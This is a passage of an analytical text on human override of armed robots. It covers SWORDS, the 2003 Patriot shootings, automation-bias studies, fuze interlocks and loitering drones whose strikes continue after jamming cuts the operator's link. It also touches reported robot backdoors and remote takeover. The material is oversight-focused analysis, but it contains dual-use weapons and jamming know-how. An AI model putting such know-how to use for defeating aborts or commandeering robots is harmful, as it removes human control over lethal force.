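Controls that act on navigation lose much of their value once a robot has a gun. A no-go zone protects whatever is inside it from a vacuum, because the vacuum has to drive there to do harm. A robot with a machine gun can hit people several hundred metres inside a zone it never enters. Designers would need separate interlocks on the gun, such as mechanical stops that keep it from turning towards a school, and a shot in a permitted direction could still hit a passer-by.

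### What changes when a robot carries a weapon

A vacuum that misses a corner can clean it the next day, and a warehouse carrier can stop halfway through most jobs. But a shot can't be undone, so a stop control on an armed robot is useful only before the robot fires. The time available to use it depends on how quickly the robot or its operator goes from detecting a target to firing.

The off-switch game puts this into numbers. The earlier example gave a good action a value of +10 and a bad one −20. If the bad action is killing a bystander, −1,000 may be nearer the mark, though any such figure is arbitrary. Even a robot that is 99% sure then gets

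0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1

from acting, so it should do nothing. But that assumes that doing nothing costs nothing. If the robot guards a gate and attackers will get in unless it fires, inaction might be worth −5, and the same robot does better to shoot. An armed robot often has no harmless default, so its designers can't settle every doubtful case by having it stop.

An armed robot that stops in a street can also be dangerous after the fighting, because whoever reaches it first may take its loaded gun.

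An army robot also faces an enemy who wants it to fail. The failure rates that manufacturers calculate for warehouse robots describe parts that wear out at random times, but an enemy can choose the worst moment, put a decoy in front of the camera or jam the radio. If the robot stops when it loses its signal, the enemy can stop it by jamming the radio. If it carries on, jamming cuts off the people who might have stopped it. Some drones already home in on a target without a link.

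Unlike warehouse staff, who usually know that robots are around and can learn where the stop buttons are, people in a war zone never agreed to be near an armed robot and may not recognise it. They may run when they see it, which can look threatening on a camera. They can't safely walk up to it and press a stop button, and an army wouldn't want a large one on the outside because enemy soldiers could press it too. That leaves the operator as nearly the only person who can stop the robot, so bystanders depend on him to be watching.

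### Why 99% accuracy can mean half the targets are wrong

Software that identifies targets can be unsafe even if it rarely makes mistakes, because the reliability of its warnings also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area, ten of them military, and a classifier is right 99% of the time about each kind. It would correctly flag about ten military vehicles and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half of its warnings would be false.

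| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the area | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Classified as military | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Classified as civilian | 0.1 | 980.1 | 980.2 |

The classifier flags about 20 vehicles, and half of them are civilian. It wrongly flags only 1% of civilian vehicles, but they outnumber military vehicles 99 to 1. If one of the thousand vehicles were military instead of ten, about 91% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. On a battlefield where half the vehicles are military, only 1% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. A test with equal numbers of tanks and cars could therefore make a weapon look far safer than it would be in a city.

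In the original example, 99% of the flags would be right only if the classifier mistook no more than about one in 9,900 civilian vehicles for a military one. Having a person review the 20 flagged vehicles can also help. If the reviewer is also right 99% of the time, independently of the software, about 9.8 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones remain flagged.

The operator is rarely that independent, because he usually looks at the same picture as the software. If dust or a decoy makes him repeat 30% of the software's mistakes with civilian vehicles, about three civilian vehicles stay on the list, nearly a quarter of the total. A two-channel stop circuit has the same weakness when water gets into both channels. A reviewer with another source of information, such as a second camera at a different angle, would help more than a second person at the same screen.

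A vacuum with a 1% error rate might mistake 0.2 square metres of a 20-square-metre floor for furniture and leave that area dusty, which hardly anyone would notice.

### The armed robots sent to Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq. The American company Foster-Miller built them by mounting a machine gun on the Talon, its tracked bomb-disposal robot and a rival of the PackBot. An operator drove the robot, aimed the gun and fired it by remote control from up to about a kilometre away. SWORDS couldn't select targets, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon system under the US definition.

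The Army still considered the controls of an ordinary bomb-disposal robot insufficient for SWORDS. Michael Zecca, who managed the programme, told reporters in 2007 that earlier robots had sometimes spun out of control and that weak signals could delay commands by up to eight seconds. Engineers therefore made SWORDS ignore commands that didn't arrive promptly. They also added a kill switch and a three-part arming procedure with physical and electronic safeties.

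The rule about late commands is especially important for a gun. In eight seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 12 metres, enough to walk out of the line of fire or into it, so an order to fire that arrives that late may no longer fit the situation. A good design would still accept a late order to stop, because stopping is usually still worthwhile. The arming procedure works as an interlock, since a single wrong button press can't fire the gun.

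Reports that the robots had malfunctioned appeared in April 2008. Kevin Fahey, an Army official responsible for ground-force equipment, said at a conference that a gun had moved when it wasn't supposed to, but that no shots were fired and nobody was hurt. Some websites turned this into a story that the robots had aimed at American soldiers and that the Army had then withdrawn them from Iraq.

Foster-Miller denied that the Army had withdrawn the robots. It described three cases of unintended movement, all in testing before the Army certified the robots as safe in 2006. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, testers left a robot on a 45-degree slope until its motor overheated and shut off, and the robot slid down. The company said it had since added duplicate wiring and double soldering.

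Both sides agree that something moved when it shouldn't have, but there is no good evidence that a robot turned on its own troops in Iraq. The slide down the slope involved the tracks and not the gun. The public statements don't make clear whether Fahey meant either of the other faults, and settling this would require the detailed test records.

A loose wire can move a robot without any command, so neither a careful operator nor software that rejects late commands could have prevented the movement. A physical safety that blocks the trigger would still have kept the gun from firing. The next safeguard would have been the kill switch, which depended on the operator noticing the movement in time and on the radio working.

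In Iraq the robots mostly guarded fixed positions, and there is no public record of one firing at an enemy. The new controls were therefore never used in the situation they were built for, with an operator under fire, a poor signal and people moving in and out of view.

### Remote takeover and the US lists of 2026

The United States began to treat the takeover of robots as a national-security problem in 2026. Its measures cover both vacuums and walking robots, and deal mostly with where a product comes from.

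On 8 June the Pentagon added the robot maker Unitree and the lidar maker RoboSense to its list of "Chinese Military Companies", according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The list is usually called the 1260H list, after the section of the law that requires it. RoboSense's rival Hesai was already on it, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*.

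A robot may use lidar for both SLAM and its protective stop, so both could fail together if someone altered the sensor's readings to make a wall seem further away. But the Pentagon can list a company for its ties to the Chinese military or defence industry without finding a fault in its sensors.

The listing mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. WilmerHale explains that since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not make or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods that include their products. The second ban exempts products that merely contain a listed company's parts, so the Pentagon could still buy an American robot with a RoboSense lidar, unless another rule forbids it.

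Private companies may keep using the sensors. Hesai's sensors are in American robotaxis and trucks, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*. On 18 August, a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had denied Hesai due process but left the company on the list (Clough, 2026, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*). The SAFE LiDAR Act, a bill to restrict Chinese lidar more widely, went to committee in December 2025, and LegiScan's *SAFE LiDAR Act* (2025) shows no progress since.

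On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List, so new models can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The FCC (2026) quotes a security finding by other government agencies that hostile actors could use data from such robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the finding also covers the risk of "unsecure over-the-air updates".

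The agencies based this partly on real incidents, which K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) summarises. One is the flaw that exposed thousands of home vacuums in early 2026. An attack method that became known in September 2025 reportedly affected Unitree robots and let an intruder take over one robot and scan for others nearby, so an attack might spread between robots. A report from April 2025 described a possible built-in backdoor in four-legged robots that gave outsiders full control and access to the camera feed.

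A robot falls under the listing if it moves on the ground, operates at a distance from its human operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including its dock, and has a sensor, control software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. The FCC confirmed that vacuums qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. Warehouse carriers that follow fixed paths may also qualify, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Drones are listed separately.

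An American brand name does not exempt a robot from the ban, but qualifying as a domestic product does. That generally requires manufacture in the United States and more than 65% American parts by cost, though according to Tom's Hardware, the rule waives the parts requirement for ordinary off-the-shelf products. A new Roomba built in Asia would therefore need an exemption, but a vacuum assembled in Ohio from mostly foreign parts might not. Place of manufacture is a poor guide to the risk of takeover, because a badly protected server can expose vacuums from any factory.

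According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep selling models that the agency has already authorised, owners may keep using them, and the ban doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. The ban therefore covers a new foreign vacuum model but not an army robot bought by the Pentagon.

If applied strictly, the listing would have blocked many software updates, making older robots less secure. The FCC waived that restriction until at least 1 January 2029, so manufacturers can still fix flaws like the one in the DJI vacuums.

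Manufacturers can apply to the Pentagon for an exemption. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) lists what applicants must provide: the company's owners, the origin of all parts and software, who is responsible for updates, and a dated plan for moving production to the United States. Those details could reveal a foreign government's influence over a robot. The requirements Morgan Lewis lists don't include an independent stop button, a way to disconnect the robot from its maker's server, or a rule for what the robot does when it loses its signal.

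The mower maker Husqvarna received an exemption on 9 September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. The exemption lasts as long as the company keeps to its plan for American production and passes updated security checks. By late October, the Californian company Matic had an exemption for its robot floor cleaner, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Safety standards for mowers require Husqvarna's machines to have a prominent stop button. The published application requirements would still allow a vacuum's pause command to travel through the same server an intruder might control.

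## The Patriot missile system in 2003: a veto with seconds to use it

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery launches missiles by itself unless its crew stops it, whereas a SWORDS robot could fire only when its operator pulled the trigger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Crews were on duty both times and could have prevented the launches.

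### How Patriot selects a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter and several launchers. The radar tracks objects in the air. A computer classifies each object mainly by its flight profile, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmitters), and ranks the hostile ones by urgency.

Another clue comes from identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves little, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may lack the right code.

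John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, so the crew is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew is "on the loop". In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight, but there is little time. A missile averaging 1,000 metres per second would reach an aircraft 20 kilometres away in 20 seconds.

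Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects fly. Patriot covers the crowded air below. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode too unreliable against aircraft in unusual situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley's main objection is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few chances for the crew to influence an engagement once it has begun.

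### The Tornado: about a minute to decide

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The Patriot crew launched a missile in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

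The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But they didn't know that, and if the symbol had been right, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting. They could also have asked battalion headquarters about the track, though only through a radio relay at another battery.

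Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were generally using automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry describes a crew who decided to engage and then launched. If a person did approve the shot, their involvement made no difference, because the crew were relying on the same wrong symbol.

### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This interlock was meant to give people a second look at every target.

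The veto failed on 2 April 2003, when Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, he had listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile, apparently heading for the troops it was protecting. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two launches, which killed White.

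Hawley's version differs on two points. He says radar interference had produced a false track, so there was no missile. The Patriot interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found White's jet, which happened to be nearby. Hawley also says the officer in charge at the command centre never meant to order a launch. The officer said "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare, not knowing or not remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired.

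On this account, the interlock had a serious design flaw, because the same command both prepared the launchers to fire and allowed the computer to fire them. A separate firing permission would have preserved a second check before launch. The officer could also have left the launchers on standby or switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode first. His last chance was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board later found that there had been enough evidence to do so, but Hawley considers this hindsight. Whatever blame the officer deserved, an abort would have required him to realise within seconds that he had started an attack and that its target was false.

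### Four safeguards that failed

The computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched them.

Broad rules were especially risky because so many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. The two mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft amounted to only about 0.005% of coalition flights, but 18% of the 11 engagements. The classifier in the vehicle example had the same problem. The Board adds that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a one-in-a-million error rate could be expected to cause a shooting.

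In the Tornado case, identification failed on both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning. The battery's encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" throughout the war and that exercises before the war had shown this. In the F/A-18 case, a better transponder might not have helped if Hawley is right, since a false track does not correspond to a real aircraft that could reply.

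The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked information from other units, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it had no direct voice or data link to headquarters. The British board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The battery was allowed to fire in self-defence without that link, whereas a warehouse carrier that loses contact with its control system normally stops.

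The F/A-18 case shows that links can also spread an error. Three reports of the same missile seemed to confirm each other, but they weren't independent if the same thing, such as interference, could mislead all the radars.

Training made crews less likely to notice any of this. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the Ministry of Defence. They practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Hawley had warned the Army about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is judging his own prediction, but a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

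These causes have different remedies. More time to decide might have saved the Tornado, but probably only if the crew had used it to question the symbol. Loading the Mode 1 codes might have saved it without any human judgement in the final minute. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who was with another Patriot crew when a technician from Raytheon, the system's maker, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" This is only one person's recollection, but it illustrates how useful someone with information from outside the display can be.

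### What changed afterwards

After the second shooting, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval. The Patriots did not fire again in that phase of the war. As Hawley points out, there were also no more missiles to shoot down, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

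The commander-in-chief of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on these recommendations was under way. These measures would have given the Tornado's crew a chance to learn of the fault and use the existing procedures for flying without IFF.

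The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, and new software, displays and training to support that control. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that courses were hardly any longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

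Sharing information also remained difficult. Behrens, a colonel who spent his career in Army air defence, writes that the Pentagon still struggles to make the services' systems and procedures work together.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies, even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

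Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using a task much like the one Patriot crews faced. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. Most then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

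People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of all disagreements. They were about three percentage points more likely to switch when the identification was harder. They followed a human slightly more often than an AI when the source was described as well tested, but followed the AI more often when the source was described as still in testing.

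The main finding was that people with a little knowledge or experience of AI followed the algorithm more than those with none, while those with the most were again more sceptical. The table shows the estimated probability of switching after advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
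| Practical experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This suggests that a short introduction to an automated weapon could be worse than none, which fits Hawley's complaint about brief training. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone, so the difference may have other causes.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias because it counts people who accepted correct advice along with those who accepted wrong advice. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, much more than a trained operator with independent evidence has.

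Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable participants because there is no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. This is doubtful for Patriot crews, because the Army had trained them to trust the computer and they believed their own lives were at risk. That pressure might make them defer to the computer more than the public would, or their knowledge of the equipment might make them defer less. Testing this would take an experiment with trained crews at their own displays, with some false tracks that they could detect by checking another source.

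### Later shootings

The closest later parallel happened over the Red Sea in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew mistook both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking ships there. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation.

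Several of the failures from 2003 recurred on the Gettysburg. Its IFF equipment was unreliable, and the crew members on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that should have shown them friendly aircraft had repeatedly failed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group, so its crew had little practice working with the carrier's crew.

People on the ship could call off an attack by voice, but others ignored or didn't hear their calls to cease fire. The Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on friendly forces. Commanders realised what was happening too late to use it, according to Seck (2025) in *Five minutes of chaos*.

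In this case, the captain decided to fire, and the investigators held him responsible. Having a human decide didn't prevent the mistake, although faulty equipment had given him a poor basis for his decision. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million fixing this and other faults in the ships' combat system, and has started 15 training initiatives.

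The shootings of 2026 are harder to compare. In March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a fighter pilot, not an automated ground system, and says it is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data listed the losses as friendly fire in September, but that classification does not explain the cause.

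The US lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December, and early indications are that another American fighter shot it down (Gordon, 2026, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*). If these accounts are right, pilots fired in both cases, so automatic launch is not a common factor, though failed identification may turn out to be one.

### The case for letting Patriot fire by itself

Defenders of the automatic mode argue that requiring human approval can be deadlier than doing without it. A ballistic missile with a range R of 150 kilometres, flying the most efficient path, stays in the air for roughly

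√(2R/g) = √(2 × 150,000 / 9.81) ≈ 175 seconds,

ignoring air resistance. The battery detects it only after launch and has to intercept it well before it lands, which may leave about a minute. If ten missiles arrive together and an operator takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after 150 seconds, too late for most of them.

Although Hawley criticizes how the Army used Patriot, he accepts this argument for mass missile attacks. He warns that operators who trust the computer too little could also be overwhelmed. This is the main reason the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception for supervised defensive systems. Patriot's results in 2003 support the argument too. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements with Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

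People also make these mistakes without an automatic mode. In 2003, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew had mistaken for an enemy missile site. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Patriot shootings alongside three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. In the 1988 case, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes killed 290 people on an Iranian airliner. The passengers might have survived if the crew had put more trust in the ship's computer, which correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

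The time pressure that justifies automatic fire against ballistic missiles is weaker for most other targets. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and was not facing dozens of missiles at once. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the Iraq war, in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

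One compromise is to allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and require the crew's approval for everything else, but then the computer's classification determines whether the crew must be asked. The batteries were set this way on 2 April 2003, and the computer had classified the track that led to White's death as a ballistic missile.

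## Attack drones and loitering munitions: calling off a strike when the link fails

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. Its operator may have minutes or hours to call off an attack, far longer than a Patriot crew has. But the order has to reach a drone flying away from its operator, towards an enemy trying to jam the radio signal. Jamming has become so common in Ukraine that both sides now use drones that can finish an attack after losing contact.

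### From launch to impact

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types of loitering munition and found that makers advertise most of them as needing a person's approval for each strike. The table shows how two munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) carry out a strike. The Harop sends video to an operator, who picks the target, while the older Harpy finds enemy radars by itself.

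| Stage | What the munition does | What the Harop's operator can do | What the Harpy's operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Flies towards the search area | Choose the area | Choose the area and the radar frequencies to look for |
| Arming | Readies its warhead at a safe distance | Change its course | Nothing |
| Search | Circles for up to nine hours | Move it elsewhere | Nothing |
| Target choice | Aims at one object | Inspect the target on video, then approve or refuse | Nothing |
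| Dive | Flies into the target | Abort, and attack again later | Nothing |
| Impact | Detonates | Nothing | Nothing |

The Harpy column describes the version that IAI advertises as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" in *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025). This version meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. IAI also developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s, and Bode and Watts note that nobody outside the armed forces can verify which mode they use.

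The crew of a targeted radar may have more influence over a Harpy's dive than the people who launched it. If the crew switch off the radar, the Harpy can break off the attack and go back to circling. The people who launched it made their decision at launch, up to nine hours earlier, and a bus full of civilians may have parked beside the radar since then. The Harpy would not detect the bus, because its sensor registers only radio signals.

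One advantage of the Harpy is that it targets high-powered radars, which few civilians have. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article in which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street has no such radar in their backpack. A camera system that looks for soldiers, however, could mistake the child for a soldier.

The American Switchblade 600 works more like the Harop. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), it flies up to 80 kilometres, circles while the operator confirms the target, and attacks what the operator taps on a tablet. If civilians appear, the operator can "wave off" the attack at any time and later send the drone at the same target or another one. AeroVironment has kept the wave-off feature in its newer models, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next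 Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025).

A wave-off is an override, but unlike a stopped robot vacuum, a munition that has been waved off is still in the air with a warhead and a draining battery. Somebody has to decide where it should come down.

The wave-off also depends on a working radio link. IAI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025) claims that the Harop is immune to jamming of satellite navigation. That helps the drone track its position, but the abort command travels over a different signal. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes IAI's promise that operators of a smaller model can stop an attack "at any stage", but they can do so only while they have contact with the drone.

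Even with a good link, the operator may come to do less. AeroVironment advertises the Switchblade 400 as capable of "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats". If the drone did all three by itself, the operator could still wave off the strike and so would be on the loop, like a Patriot crew in automatic mode.

### The arming interlock

A munition must not explode when a soldier drops it or just after launch. Fuze designers prevent this with a safe-and-arm device, an interlock that keeps the detonator from setting off the main charge until certain physical conditions are met. In many designs, a metal barrier sits between the detonator and the main charge and moves aside only when the munition arms.

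The US military standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. According to an older edition on eMilSpec, at least one feature must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move or after launch. The fuze must also delay arming until the munition has reached a safe distance.

Launch acceleration is a common first condition. Suppose a launcher accelerates a munition at 20 times gravity for a tenth of a second. Its speed changes by

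20 × 9.81 × 0.1 ≈ 19.6 metres per second.

A munition that falls 1.5 metres off a truck hits the ground at

√(2 × 9.81 × 1.5) ≈ 5.4 metres per second,

so a sensor that requires a change of 15 metres per second would respond to the launch and ignore the fall. The second condition might be five seconds of flight, by which time a drone moving at 30 metres per second is 150 metres away.

If each feature fails once in a thousand munitions and the failures are independent, both fail in one munition in a million. That is the highest failure rate that the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* allows before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. A shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts, would raise the real rate, as it would for the two channels of a warehouse robot's stop circuit.

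In *Proving Fuze Safety*, Redington (2024) traces the rule of two conditions to the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly relied on one mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off by accident. He writes that most safety requirements were introduced because soldiers and civilians had been killed.

The interlock mainly protects the people who make, carry and launch the weapon. MIL-STD-1316E counts failures only until the munition is a safe distance away or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection", after which the fuze is supposed to work.

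The interlock can't tell a lawful target from an unlawful one because it measures things like launch acceleration and distance flown, which are the same whether the drone is heading for a tank or an ambulance. Conference slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, list inadvertent firing and wrong target identification as separate hazards of unmanned systems. Better target software could reduce the second hazard, though even a classifier that is right 99% of the time can produce many false alarms.

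Small quadcopters don't fit the old rule well because they take off gently, with an acceleration that a bumpy car ride could match. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) describes new American guidance for remotely controlled fuzes, meant to make armed drones safe to recover as well as to launch. A remote arming command could also make detonation depend on human approval. If the drone needed that command shortly before impact and the link had failed, it would hit the target without exploding, so an enemy could prevent the explosion by jamming the link.

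### Why jamming led to drones that finish the attack

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming works best against them near the target, because in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres away from the drone, and a jammer of equal power sits on the target 400 metres ahead. The drone then receives the jammer's signal

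(10,000 / 400)² = 625 times

as strongly as the pilot's. When the drone was halfway, the two signals were equally strong. Changing frequency can help, but hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail during the last part of the attack.

Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the final approach by itself. The pilot flies until the target appears on the screen, marks it and confirms. The software stores the image, compares it with each new camera frame, and steers to keep the target centred. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which a drone loses its signal several times, shows a message that it is waiting for target confirmation, and then locks on. The confirmation is an interlock, but once the pilot gives it, the drone no longer needs the link.

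In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says he could never have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this guidance. He also says the software has learned to recognise vehicles such as cars and motorcycles, and can shift an imprecise mark onto one of them. Ukraine says that a human must make every decision to strike. But if the software moves the mark, the human has approved only a rough location and the software has picked the exact object, which could matter a great deal when two similar vehicles are side by side.

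### The last 13 seconds

Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second and its operator locks the target at 600 metres. Impact is

600 / 30 = 20 seconds

away. If the link fails at 400 metres, the operator has had control for about 7 seconds since the lock, and the last

400 / 30 ≈ 13 seconds

have no human control at all. In that time, somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 20 metres, enough to come out of a house and reach the vehicle that the drone is about to hit.

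A perfect link wouldn't make all 20 seconds usable. An operator may need two seconds to notice the person and press the abort button. If the drone can then accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², shifting its path by 20 metres takes

√(2 × 20 / 10) = 2 seconds.

An abort is therefore of little use if something appears in the last four seconds. If the link fails at 400 metres, an abort helps only if something appears in about the first five seconds after the lock.

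The picture is also worst in those early seconds. A camera with a 90° field of view takes in a scene twice as wide as its distance, so at 600 metres an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 1,200 metres. A five-metre vehicle is then only 8 pixels wide, and at 400 metres it is 12. At 100 metres it would be 48 pixels wide, and the operator might make out a red cross or a passenger, but by then the screen has been blank for ten seconds. Many larger munitions have a zoom lens, which helps, but without one an operator may be approving a strike on a target they can barely see.

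Better software can lengthen the time a drone flies without human control. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the American think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers these distances in 10, 33 and 67 seconds. The longer range gives the operator more time to reconsider while the link works, but if the link fails just after the drone locks on at two kilometres, it flies for more than a minute with nobody able to stop it.

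### What a drone can do when the link fails

A warehouse carrier that loses its signal stops, with little harm done, but an armed drone can respond in at least five ways, all of which can hurt someone.

| Lost-link behaviour | Main risks | Can jamming prevent the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It brings a live warhead home and may lead the enemy to the operator | Yes |
| Loiter | Its battery runs down, and it then needs another plan | Yes, unless contact returns in time |
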